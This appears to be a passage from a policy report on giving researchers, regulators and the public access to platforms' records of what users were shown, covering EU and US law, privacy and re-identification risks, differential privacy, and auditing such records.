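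*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) sets out a plan from the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, whose report Boutopoulou led. The taskforce wants clearer guidance on automatic data collection now and legal protection for it later, a move towards continuous data donation, and eventually an independent statutory body that would supply researchers with data that platforms do not publish. This body could spare researchers from negotiating with each platform, but it would take the longest of these proposals to set up, since nobody has settled who would govern, fund or design it.

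A Brazilian statute on children's safety online, in force since March 2026, requires that academic institutions have access to data on how products affect children. NetLab UFRJ notes that the statute does not explain how institutions can get the data.

### What regulators can demand

Article 40 lets the Irish regulator or the European Commission order a very large platform, without anyone else's approval, to hand over the data they need to check whether it is obeying the Act. They can order it to explain how its recommender systems work and how it tests them. The Commission can also inspect a company's premises, bring in outside experts, and order access to databases and algorithms.

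The European Commission used several of these powers against X on January 17, 2025. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* reports that the Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it by February 15. The Commission also requested access to some of the commercial interfaces that let software retrieve data from X.

On the same day, the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms until the end of the year, unless the investigation ended sooner. The Commission calls this a retention order, and it does not require a company to hand anything over. In January 2026 the Commission extended the order to the end of that year and applied it to documents about Grok, X's chatbot, which users had used to make sexual images of women and children. A spokesperson summarized the order as "keep your internal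 documents, don't get rid of them" (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*). It opened one on January 26 and also widened its older investigation into X's recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

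Regulators can therefore act quickly to save evidence, but only if it still exists. For example, a regulator might hear in June about self-harm videos that children saw in March. If the platform deletes its feed logs after 60 days, an immediate order would save only the last 60 days of logs, not those from March. The orders against X also concerned internal documents, which can show what engineers changed but not what any user saw.

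British law comes closer to requiring an exposure record, though only after a child has died. At a coroner's request, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a platform to report what content the child encountered and how, including the role of algorithms. In 2025 Parliament added a power to have such data preserved. The inquest into the 2017 death of 14-year-old Molly Russell showed the need for this information. The inquest heard that of 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Those figures exclude posts she saw but did not save, like or share.

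Giving officials access to records of what millions of people watch is dangerous in itself. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who once worked at Google, warned a US Senate subcommittee that transparency laws must not become a back door for government surveillance (*Statement of Daphne Keller*, 2022). She wanted legislators to state explicitly that people keep their existing protections against searches. She also noted that a researcher who finds signs of a crime in private data might report them to the police, who would then have obtained that information without a warrant.

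She went further and argued that laws meant to support public research should not create new duties to give data to the government. Regulators would then have to rely on researchers or the company to check exposure records. A compromise is to let the regulator search the records by account code, without names, and only to judge the platform's conduct. EU law already limits regulators' use of data obtained under Article 40 to checking compliance with the Act.

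### A public record of what was recommended

Journalists, activists and rival platforms get little from either of these channels. In *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, which predates his thesis and the Digital Services Act, Leerssen (2020) argues that the law should also make some data available to anyone. Platforms would publish anonymised, real-time figures on which items their recommender systems show most, in which countries and to which age groups. People could search the figures on a website, and software could collect them automatically.

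One advantage of public access is that nobody has to decide who deserves it. Leerssen recalls Facebook's trouble choosing fact-checkers. The company was criticised for including the Daily Caller, a right-wing site that many on the left accused of spreading disinformation, and faced another dispute when the conservative Weekly Standard rated a left-leaning site's article false. A regulator choosing which journalists to trust with data would face the same kind of dispute, and would also be suspected of rewarding friendly coverage.

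Speed also matters, because academic research is slow and a reporter covering an election needs to know this week which videos are spreading. Leerssen expects published figures to serve as an early warning that leads others to investigate. They would also let outsiders check the regulators, because governments sometimes informally pressure platforms to promote or bury content. If a topic suddenly vanished from the figures, people could ask why. He admits that these benefits are largely speculative, since nobody has built such a system, and suggests starting with a pilot.

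He also wants platforms to publish individual decisions to demote a post. Platforms often refuse to list the posts they delete, because the material may be illegal, but that excuse does not apply to posts they have decided to leave up.

The advertising repositories that the Digital Services Act requires are the closest existing equivalent to a public record of what users were shown. They show how many people an advertisement reached without identifying them. They must cover all advertisements, not only political ones, and offer a search page and automated access. Before the Act, journalists used voluntary archives to follow election campaigns, although Mozilla researchers found the automated access to Facebook's archive so faulty that it was practically unusable.

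The repositories also show how public records can fail. NetLab UFRJ reports continuing problems with completeness and with comparing platforms. When Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, it also removed access to its archive of past EU political advertisements. In Brazil, the electoral court ordered platforms that accept political advertising to publish what each advertisement cost and how many people it reached. Google and the video app Kwai announced that they would stop accepting such advertising, but some has continued to appear without the required information. A law on public feed data should therefore let independent archives copy the figures as they are published, so that a company cannot withdraw them later.

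The bill in the US Senate includes part of Leerssen's idea, because it would require real-time data on viral content as well as a library of advertisements. Keller strongly supports public access without gatekeepers, but she pointed out that it can burden people whose posts are included. An earlier draft would have covered accounts with 25,000 followers. She was approaching that number on Twitter, and told the senators that the reporting would change what she wrote and stop her from chatting there with old friends. She thought the case for publication was strongest for advertisements and posts by commercial publishers. Leerssen proposes that platforms publish only general descriptions, such as language and keywords, of content below a minimum level of popularity.

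The main limitation of public data is that it must leave out the most revealing details. Suppose a public table shows that videos with a self-harm hashtag appeared 1,000 times in one day in the feeds of Irish 14-year-olds. That could mean 1,000 children saw one video each or, far more alarmingly, that 20 children saw 50 each. Publishing the number of accounts would distinguish the two cases, but classmates might be able to identify 20 children in a small country, so a careful regulator would remove the figure. The table also could not show whether the dieting videos came first. Leerssen accepts that publicity puts "hard limits" on what platforms can disclose, so he wants public data to supplement other forms of access.

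### One study by three routes

The psychologist's question shows how much the choice of route matters. The table assumes that TikTok has kept the records.

| | Vetted researcher | Regulator | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 33 weeks on paper, and so far longer in practice | Weeks to obtain documents, but years to reach a public finding | A day or less |
| Detail | Each item shown to each account in her sample | The same, plus internal documents and engineers' explanations | Totals for popular videos by country and age group |
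| Independence | She chooses the question and publishes the answer, but needs a regulator's approval | Free of the company, but officials decide what to investigate and publish | Anyone can analyse it, but the company compiles it |

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and announced its preliminary finding on rabbit holes in November 2026, more than two and a half years later. A child who was 14 at the start was 16 or 17 by then. The Commission presumably saw a good deal of evidence in that time, but parents and researchers could not examine it.

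These three forms of access work best together. For example, a journalist might notice in April, from published statistics, that 14-year-olds are being shown more self-harm videos. The regulator could order TikTok that same week to preserve the relevant records before they are deleted. The psychologist could then test whether the increase was concentrated among children who had watched dieting videos, and the regulator could use her results to decide what to demand from the company. If the law gave access only to researchers, she might not learn of the increase until the records had been deleted.

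The model clause on exposure records could continue as follows:

6. Vetted researchers may request exposure records. A platform may not refuse because it lacks a record that this law required it to keep.
7. An independent body must hold the records of a random 1% of accounts, with codes instead of names. Vetted researchers may analyse them there without a separate request to the platform.
8. The regulator may search the records to check the platform's conduct. It may not use them to investigate users, or pass them to the police.
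9. Each day, the platform must publish the most-shown public items in each country and age group, with the number of impressions. Anyone may copy and keep these figures.

Paragraph 7 is meant to shorten the queue. On a platform with 200 million users, the sample would contain 2 million accounts. If one user in a thousand is a 14-year-old who watches dieting videos, the sample would include about 2,000 of them, enough for a first test. The psychologist would still need approval for her project, but she would not have to spend 33 weeks arguing over a file that other researchers also want. The disadvantage is that a second organisation would hold the viewing histories of 2 million people, many of them children, and removing their names would not be enough to protect them.

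## Protecting the privacy of the people in the records

A stranger can learn from an exposure record what illness someone has, whom they are attracted to, how they vote and who their friends are. Suppose one man's record contains dozens of videos about living with HIV, an advertisement for a local clinic and posts by members of a gay choir. Even without his name, a reader would learn a great deal about him, and the choir posts would help identify him.

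Someone who reads a user's record might draw false conclusions from it, because a platform chooses items by guessing what will interest each user. A woman who lingers on a video about alcoholism because her brother drinks may receive twenty more, and an employer who saw her record might conclude that she is an alcoholic. EU law gives extra protection to data about health, politics and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data from which others can infer such things, so a European law on exposure records would probably have to meet the GDPR's stricter conditions for such data.

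The record also contains posts by people who never agreed to appear in it. Keller told the US Senate that hiding the account holder's identity does not help when a privately shared post discusses a named person's cancer or bereavement. She asked whether researchers should have easier access to a post shared with five thousand friends than to one shared with twenty. A cautious drafter could exclude private messages and replace each friends-only post with a code and its general topic.

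### Finding people in data without names

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, replacing each name with a number. Within days, two New York Times reporters identified No. 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for local landscapers and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

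Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommender system. It assured customers that they probably could not reliably identify even their own ratings in the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a few known facts about a subscriber could be enough to find their record. The researchers' program compared those facts with every record, gave more weight to rarely rated films, and accepted the best match only if it was well ahead of the next best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on the film website IMDb and found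 two very strong matches, which exposed apparent political views and other sensitive information.

A few ordinary facts can identify someone because few other people share the combination. Suppose a platform has 200 million users, and a passenger on a train sees three videos on Maria's phone, each of which the platform showed to 1 user in 1,000. Each video reached 200,000 people. If the three audiences were unrelated, on average 200 people would have received the first two videos and 0.2 people all three. Real audiences overlap, so the passenger might need to see several more videos, but he also knows when she watched them. Once he finds her record, he can read the rest of it. The TikTok histories that volunteers donated for *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) contained about 39,000 different videos each.

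Web browsing records can also identify people. Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, studied 2,148 Germans for a month and found that 95% had a unique list of four most-visited sites. Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, used the same data to train a model that matched short bursts of browsing to the right person 89.8% of the time. They call this an upper bound because they split the sessions between training and testing at random, instead of training on earlier sessions and testing on later ones. The model also had demographic data, so its accuracy does not come from browsing alone. Finding one person among 200 million would be harder than among 2,000, although Oliveira and colleagues found that adding one more site to the list made up for having more users in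 the data.

The closest evidence on feeds comes from *De-anonymizing Web Browsing Data with Social Networks*, by Su, Shukla and colleagues. People follow different combinations of accounts, so the set of links in each person's feed is distinctive. The researchers matched each anonymous browsing history to the social media profile whose feed best fit its links. With 30 links from Twitter, they could find the right profile more than half the time, according to Princeton University's *Your 'anonymized' web browsing history may not be anonymous*. IBTimes UK reported that they identified over 70% of 374 volunteers from among hundreds of millions of profiles. They had only the links people clicked, whereas an exposure record would list the feed itself.

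### Who might misuse the records

Hackers or staff could steal the records, and users can't change their viewing history after a theft as they could change a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to settle appeals about users' ages. In 2022 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data while trying to find the source of leaks.

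Researchers could pass records on, as one did in the Cambridge Analytica affair, or lose a laptop that contains them. They could also recognise somebody they know in the records.

Governments would want the records too. Forbes reported in 2024 that US investigators had sent a suspected money launderer links to YouTube tutorials and then obtained a court order for the names, addresses and activity of everyone who had watched them over about a week. The videos had more than 30,000 views. If a platform now deletes its feed logs after 60 days, the police cannot find out from them in December who saw a video in March. A law that made platforms keep the logs for 18 months would make that possible. People might then avoid some subjects. Keller cites research on how surveillance discourages people from speaking online or searching for information about health and birth control.

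People close to the user may be a greater danger than any of these. If a 14-year-old has told nobody that he is gay, a parent who picks up his unlocked phone and requests his history would receive 18 months of evidence that he is. A violent partner could do the same to find out whether a woman had been shown advice about leaving. The right to an easy copy helps researchers and bereaved families, but it makes this threat worse.

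### Whether compulsory access is itself a violation

Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, made the fullest case against compulsory access at the same Senate hearing as Keller. His testimony, *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure* (Harper, 2022), responds to an early draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. It defines privacy as having the power to control information about oneself and using that power according to one's interests and values. Harper argues that if a fire brigade put cameras in every home to respond faster to emergencies, it would violate people's privacy before anyone misused a picture. He argues that rules against misuse would not help, because the residents would already have lost control of the information.

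He thinks the same is true when a law takes data from a platform that users chose and gives it to researchers they did not choose. He reads privacy policies as contracts that leave users the right to exclude others from their data, which makes the data partly their property. He wrote that Congress would be treating the data as "just so much soup awaiting the ladle".

Harper also had more practical objections. The draft did not limit the subjects of research, so a future administration could approve studies of churchgoers' affairs, gun owners' friends or gay activists' organising. Each new recipient of the data would give hackers more systems to attack, such as a university's network and its student assistants' computers. The draft also protected platforms and researchers from lawsuits if they followed the privacy rules, so users would have no remedy if the rules proved inadequate. The 2023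 version kept these protections, according to *U.S. Senate Introduces Mandatory Reporting and Disclosure Law for Social Media Platforms* (2024), a comment in the Harvard Law Review. Harper told the senators that the benefits were "contingent and remote" while the privacy losses were immediate, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Hearing on Platform Transparency* records. He preferred to ask users whether they wanted to take part.

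In his opening statement, which Tech Policy Press transcribed, Persily told the senators that companies will collect and analyse the data anyway, and that the law only determines whether anyone outside them can do so too. Persily (2022), in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily*, proposed close supervision of researchers and criminal penalties for those who try to analyse individual accounts. Keller was less sure, because users agree to share data with a platform with certain expectations, and the new recipients may have weaker security.

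Persily's argument is also stronger for the bill he was defending than for exposure records. That bill mostly concerned data that companies already hold, but a duty to keep exposure records would make them store data they might otherwise delete or never collect. Keller found it odd that lawmakers would require more tracking when many campaigners want platforms to stop tracking. Supporters of exposure records therefore have to show that the knowledge gained justifies creating a new store of private data.

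Asking users' permission would respect their control, but it would produce small, skewed samples, as data donation does. A law could instead let people opt out, which would probably distort the sample less because most people keep the default. Drafters can meet the practical objections by listing the permitted subjects and making whoever holds the records pay for leaks. But anyone who accepts Harper's definition of privacy will still object, since most people in the records would not have chosen to be there.

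### EU rulings against keeping everyone's data

The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against laws that made companies keep everybody's communications data. A 2006 directive required telephone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, and to keep the records for six months to two years. The Court annulled it in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), partly because it covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to serious crime. In 2022 the Court ruled against a German law that required companies to keep such data for only four to ten weeks.

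A platform could argue that these rulings also forbid exposure records. Social networks differ from telephone companies, but in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court applied the same principle to companies that host online content. It held that the GDPR, read with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, rules out national laws that make them keep users' personal data "generally and indiscriminately". The platform could add that a list of everything a person watched is more intimate than a list of phone calls. An EU-wide law would not avoid the problem, because the law annulled in 2014 was also EU-wide.

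A government defending the law would reply that those laws helped the state investigate users, whereas this one would help outsiders investigate companies and give the police no access. The Court has also accepted some general retention with strong safeguards. In 2022 it allowed states to keep every air passenger's data for six months, but not for five years without evidence against the individual. In 2024 it let France require companies to keep everyone's internet addresses to fight online piracy, provided that they stored the data separately enough to prevent anyone from building a picture of a person's private life. That condition is hard to meet for an exposure record, because the record itself gives such a picture.

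No court appears to have ruled on a record of this kind, but keeping everybody's feed for 18 months looks vulnerable to a legal challenge. A European law would be easier to defend if it limited most people's records to a few months and reserved the 18-month period for the random 1% sample and for records that a court or regulator had frozen. Families would then have to ask for a freeze sooner.

### What US law protects

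The United States has no equivalent line of cases against general retention, and its privacy statutes would cover exposure records only in part. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids online services to give outsiders the contents of users' communications without consent. Police normally need a warrant for the contents, but they can get other records about a user by showing a judge reasonable grounds to believe they are relevant to a criminal investigation. A friends-only post in Maria's feed is content. A list of post numbers and times looks more like an ordinary record, although anyone could use the numbers to look up the public posts she was shown. Drafters can avoid this dispute by stating in the law that the whole exposure record counts as content.

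The Act also binds the service provider, so it may not protect a copy that a university holds. Keller wants data to keep its legal protection when a law requires its disclosure to researchers. She warns that courts might treat researchers who receive data by government order as part of the state. Courts might then exclude evidence of a crime that the researchers gave to the police without a warrant.

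Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after a newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Companies that supply videos may not reveal which ones an identifiable customer "requested or obtained", and customers can claim at least $2,500. In 2009 a mother who had not come out as a lesbian used this law to sue Netflix over customer ratings it had published for a contest, and Netflix settled and cancelled a second contest. But it is unclear whether a user has "requested" a video that plays automatically. Several appeals courts have held that the Act protects only information that would let an ordinary person identify the viewer, so coded records might not be protected even though an expert could match them to names. The Act also overrides any state law that requires a disclosure it forbids, so a state could not simply order platforms to hand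 over named viewing histories.

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment limits government searches, but courts have long held that it gives much less protection to information people have given to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for a week or more of phone location records, which reveal a great deal and are hard to avoid creating. Viewing histories are also revealing, but the Court called its decision narrow, so a statute should explicitly require the government to get a warrant for them.

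The Constitution protects companies too. Harper points to *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which struck down a rule letting police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not challenge a demand before complying. A US regulator that wanted to search exposure records would therefore probably have to give the platform a chance to object before a judge.

### Protections and their costs

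The simplest protection is to delete records early, since nobody can steal or demand a record that no longer exists. Oliveira and colleagues suggest limiting how long companies may keep tracking data. However, early deletion also deprives investigators of evidence.

Platforms could store each record only on the user's phone. Google announced in 2023 that it would do this with location histories, which it had previously searched when police asked who had been near a crime scene. But a phone can be lost, and a parent or partner can open it. Researchers would also have to ask each owner for the data, which would bias their samples in the same way as data donation.

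Replacing names with codes stops a researcher from casually recognising people, but anyone who knows a few facts about a user could still identify them. Changing the codes every month would limit what a match revealed, but an investigator could then no longer follow the same 14-year-olds from dieting videos in March to self-harm videos in April. Elsaghbini and colleagues suggest blurring the times and removing rare sites, though they did not test this. The Netflix attack worked even when dates were two weeks out, and removing rare items from an exposure record may remove the harmful ones.

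Researchers could instead work in a secure processing environment, as EU regulators can already require, and take away only approved results. Fewer computers would then hold the records, which would partly address Harper's concern, and staff could refuse to release small counts. But keeping the records in one place would also make it an attractive target for hackers. Persily's criminal penalties would suit this arrangement. US law already punishes disclosure of confidential census records with up to five years in prison.

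A researcher can study the records without another copy being made. She writes a program, the company runs it on the real records, and she receives only the results. She could first test the program on invented data. *Synthetic Browsing Histories for 50 Countries Worldwide* provides artificial histories, partly because people can be identified from real ones. In 2022 the US and New Zealand governments announced a pilot of this kind of privacy technology with Twitter, Microsoft and the developer OpenMined. Knott and colleagues welcomed it but warned that the tools would need regular changes as new questions arose, and that researchers should still talk to the companies' engineers. The obvious drawback is that the company under investigation produces the results.

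### How noise protects people, and whom it hides

Even totals can expose people. If one table shows that 21 pupils at a school saw a video and another shows that 20 did when Maria is left out, anyone can work out that she saw it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. A calculation is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for any set of possible results,

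P(result with Maria's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Maria's data)

The same must hold for every other person, and with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Maria can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

At this level of privacy, a statistician adds a random number to the count of accounts that received a video before publishing it. The number is drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 1/0.1 = 10. It falls between −30 and +30 about 95% of the time.

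| True number of accounts | Published figure, 95% of the time | Error, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 to 50 | 150% |
| 2,000 | 1,970 to 2,030 | 1.5% |
| 200,000 | 199,970 to 200,030 | 0.015% |

The noise is the same size in each row because it has to hide the presence of any one person, which changes a count by only one. A journalist could trust the figure of 200,000 but could not tell whether 20 Irish 14-year-olds or none had received a self-harm video.

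Counting impressions needs more noise, because one child may account for many of them. If the 20 children each received 50 self-harm videos, the true count would be 1,000. To hide any one child, the noise scale would have to be 50/0.1 = 500, and the noise could reach 1,500 either way. The statistician could count at most five impressions per child, which would cut the noise to a tenth, but the count would no longer show the heavy exposure that matters most.

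At ε = 1 the noise on a count of accounts would usually stay within 3, so the figure of 20 would be usable. But the protection would be weaker, and every answer weakens it further. Someone who asked the same question 100 times at ε = 0.1 and averaged the answers would also usually get within 3 of the truth. Operators therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the sum of the ε values. A single figure published daily at ε = 0.1 would bring that sum to 36.5 in a year, by the simplest calculation, which leaves almost no guarantee of privacy.

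Keller warned that privacy techniques such as adding noise to data can interfere with the study of small or marginalised groups, and Stray and colleagues report concerns that noise makes it hard to replicate earlier research. Facebook added noise to the web-link data it gave academics, though Persily thought the law did not require it. Noise is best suited to figures that platforms publish for everyone. Vetted researchers need access to the exact records, inside a secure environment, to study small groups of children.

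The model clause could therefore continue:

10. A platform may not use records that it keeps only because of this law to rank items or target advertisements. Anyone who uses the records to try to identify a person commits a crime.
11. The police may obtain a user's record only with a warrant that names the user or account. They may not demand a list of everyone who was shown an item.
12. Paragraphs 10 and 11 apply to every copy of a record, whoever holds it.
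13. Whoever holds the records must compensate the people in them for a leak, even if it took reasonable care.
14. Before giving users a copy of their record, a platform must ask for their password again, notify them and wait two days, during which they can cancel.

Paragraph 11 would sometimes obstruct a good investigation. After a terrorist attack, for example, detectives might want to know who had been shown the attacker's video the day before. They could still request suspects' records, but they could not search everyone else's to find new ones. Paragraph 14 would not protect a child whose parent knows the password and reads the notifications. Platforms could help by letting users hide items from their own copy while the sealed record stayed complete. But a family with a good reason to see the whole record, such as a child's death, would then have to go to court.

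## Checking the records and knowing what they can prove

The company under investigation writes the exposure record, so even a researcher with full access depends on that company's honesty and competence. Facebook once gave academics data that left out about half of its US users, apparently by accident, and the academics published papers using it before anyone noticed. A court or regulator that relies on exposure records needs a way to catch such errors, and it needs to know what an accurate record can prove.

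### How Facebook's data went wrong

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica affair became public, Facebook announced that it would support independent research on social media's role in elections and democracy (Silicon Republic, *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data*, 2019). Social Science One, which Persily co-founded, arranged academics' access to the data. The academics wanted to know which links people shared on Facebook and how many people saw and clicked on them.

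The data came late, and Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, reported that the 83 funded scholars had only part of what they had been led to expect, which made some of their projects impossible to finish. The funders recommended closing the project if Facebook missed a deadline of September 30, 2019. In December, the academics running it, de Vreese, Bastos and colleagues, wrote in Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) that Facebook still had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access". They also called for independent auditors to verify the data that platforms supply.

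Facebook released the main data set in February 2020. According to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*, the project had processed about a billion gigabytes of raw data into more than 10 trillion numbers describing 38 million web links. People had shared each of these links publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. Researchers could look up how often people in a given country and age group had viewed, clicked or shared each link.

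To protect users' privacy, Facebook added random noise to the counts and left out links whose public shares fell below a cut-off. Researchers knew how much noise to expect and could allow for it, but the cut-off was harder to deal with. In an addendum to a 2021 research note, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) compared Facebook's data with a representative panel run by Nielsen, an audience measurement company. Fake news made up 2.5% of the panel's clicks on Facebook in December 2018, but 10% of the clicks in Facebook's data. People who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so a higher proportion of fake news links passed the cut-off.

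*Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a paper on the same data, reports that the numbers of links, shares and comments followed nearly the same path over time in 46 very different countries. It attributes this to changes in Facebook's ranking, which altered how many links reached the 100-share cut-off everywhere at once. A researcher could easily have mistaken the effects of these software changes for changes in society.

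When Allen and colleagues applied Facebook's cut-off to the Nielsen panel, the share of fake news rose from 2.5% to 7%, which still left a gap of three percentage points between the two sources. Facebook had mistakenly left out all US users whose political leanings it could not detect, roughly half of the total. It admitted the error on a monthly call with some three dozen researchers on September 10, 2021, about six weeks after the original research note appeared, according to a Washington Post report reposted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Before that admission, a difference between the sources, such as how well each covered phones, could have explained the gap.

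Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who had signed the 2019 call for auditors, found the problem first. He compared the data with Facebook's own public report on widely viewed posts, according to Engadget. Facebook apologised and blamed a "technical error". By then researchers had used the data in numerous studies of misinformation, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to one such paper, warning that its data covered only the half of US users who had interacted with Facebook in certain ways.

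Allen and colleagues then repeated their analysis on corrected data. The share of fake news fell from 10% to 7%, the same as in the panel. The missing users had clicked on fake news much less than the others, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. Deliberate deception is therefore unlikely. An auditor who checked only the figures that make a company look good would have missed the error.

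The data listed links rather than accounts, so researchers could not count how many people it covered. With an exposure record, an auditor could count the account codes for each day and compare the total with the number of daily users that the company reports to its investors. This comparison would expose a record that covered only half the users.

### Independent copies of what people saw

A count of accounts would not catch a missing video or a false time. To catch those errors, an auditor needs a copy of what some people saw, obtained without going through the company's databases, and every way of getting one misses something.

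| Check | What the auditor compares with the record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Clicks or pages that a research firm logs for volunteers | People who refuse to join |
| Browser extension | Posts that appear on a volunteer's computer | Mobile apps |
| Phone screenshots | Whatever is on the screen every few seconds | Items that pass between two pictures |
| Donated file | The copy of the data that the platform gives a user | Errors the company makes in both |
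| Sock-puppet audit | Items that the platform sends to an artificial account | Different treatment of real accounts |
| Inspection by an auditor | The code and procedures that produce the record | Changes after the visit |

Browser extensions have supplied most of the independent evidence on feeds, including Mozilla's data on half a billion YouTube recommendations. But *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) cites estimates that mobile apps account for more than 80% of social media use. Browser extensions can't record what apps show, so they wouldn't reveal that a company kept perfect records for its website but poor ones for its apps.

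Software that takes screenshots can record what people see on their phones. Researchers at Stanford have used a program that takes one every five seconds. It also captures private messages and bank balances, so many people will refuse to install it. It misses any video that a person swipes past between screenshots, but an auditor needs only a sample of the items people saw to find out whether a platform has dropped items from its record. The auditor would need a continuous recording to find out whether the platform has added items nobody saw.

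Checking the exposure record against donated files seems easier, because users in the EU can already download some of their data. A mismatch would be worth investigating, but agreement would prove little, because the platform produces both, probably from the same logs.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what they receive, so they need no volunteers. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, automated such an audit for TikTok's Android app. Their software opens the For You feed, turns each video's sound and description into text, and gives the video two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely it fits a chosen topic and one for how negative its mood is. The researchers choose a target, and the software calculates a reward for each video:

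reward = 1 − (distance from the target) / √2

If the target is (1, 1), entirely on topic and entirely negative, a cheerful cat video at (0, 0) earns a reward of 0. A video at (0.8, 0.6) is about 0.45 away from the target and earns 0.68. The software likes, watches or skips videos, and learns by trial and error which actions raise its reward. In eight experiments, Le and colleagues tested whether the software could steer the feed towards chosen topics and moods. For example, it got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental health content as in a control experiment.

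The researchers designed the software to look for such videos, so their result shows how much of this material the feed will recommend to a user who seeks it out, which may be much more than an ordinary teenager would see. This is the usual objection to sock puppets, but it hardly matters when the purpose is to check a record. If TikTok sends an artificial account a self-harm video, that video must be in the record, however strangely the account behaves.

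The greater danger is that the platform recognises the test accounts and records them more carefully than real users' accounts. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during the tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Feed auditors would likewise need some real users as well as test accounts.

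### How large a sample an auditor needs

If a platform randomly drops 1% of impressions from its record, each impression that an auditor has captured independently has a 99% chance of being in the record. The chance that all n captured impressions are there is 0.99ⁿ. For 300 impressions this is 0.049, so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

If the platform has instead falsified one account in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 accounts, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the required sample size is 3 divided by the share of false entries. The table applies this rule to other cases, assuming that self-harm videos make up 1 in 10,000 impressions.

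| What the platform leaves out | Random impressions needed | Self-harm videos needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of everything | 300 | 300 |
| Half of all self-harm videos | 60,000 | 5 |
| Every self-harm video | 30,000 | 1 |

An auditor who suspects that a company is hiding something specific should therefore collect examples of it. Sock puppets like those of Le and colleagues work well for this, because they can be set up to seek out self-harm videos that a random volunteer might not see in a year.

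These calculations assume that the captured impressions are independent. If the platform has lost all records for 1 account in 100, an auditor who takes 300 impressions from ten volunteers has only about a 10% chance of including an affected account. It is better to take a few impressions from each of 300 people.

They also assume that the auditor makes no mistakes, but a screenshot may be blurred or a phone's clock may be wrong. Suppose such errors make 0.5% of captured impressions seem to be missing from an accurate record. A single mismatch would then not prove that the platform had left anything out. With 1,200 impressions, the auditor would expect about 6 mismatches from an honest platform, and about 18 from the same errors plus a platform dropping 1% of its rows. If the auditor accused a platform whenever there were 11 or more mismatches, there would be a 4% chance of wrongly accusing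 the honest platform and a 3% chance of failing to catch the one that dropped rows.

No sample of practical size would catch a company that altered one person's record, such as that of a girl whose parents were suing it. The law can make this much harder by using the digital fingerprints that the model clause already requires for removed items. Every night, the platform would calculate a fingerprint of each account's rows for that day, combine the fingerprints into a single code, and send it to the regulator. If anyone later changed a row in the girl's record, her fingerprint would no longer match. To avoid detection, the company would have to falsify the row on the day it showed her the video, before it knew that her parents would sue. If a court ordered the platform to erase some rows, the platform could delete them and keep their fingerprint.

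A fingerprint proves only that a record has not changed. If the company wrote false rows in the first place, the fingerprint would match them perfectly, so auditors still need independent samples. The model clause could continue:

15. Each day, the platform must send the regulator a fingerprint of that day's records and the number of accounts and impressions in them.
16. Every year, an auditor chosen by the regulator must compare the records with what at least 3,000 volunteers and a set of test accounts received. The platform may not try to identify these accounts or treat them differently.
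17. A platform that finds an error in its records must correct it and tell everyone who has received the affected data.

Paragraph 16 would have to override platforms' rules against fake accounts. The regulator chooses the auditor because one hired by the platform would have a reason to be lenient.

### What an accurate record leaves open

Even if the auditors find nothing wrong, a record that a 14-year-old received 200 dieting videos in a week does not show whether the feed pushed her towards them or followed her own choices.

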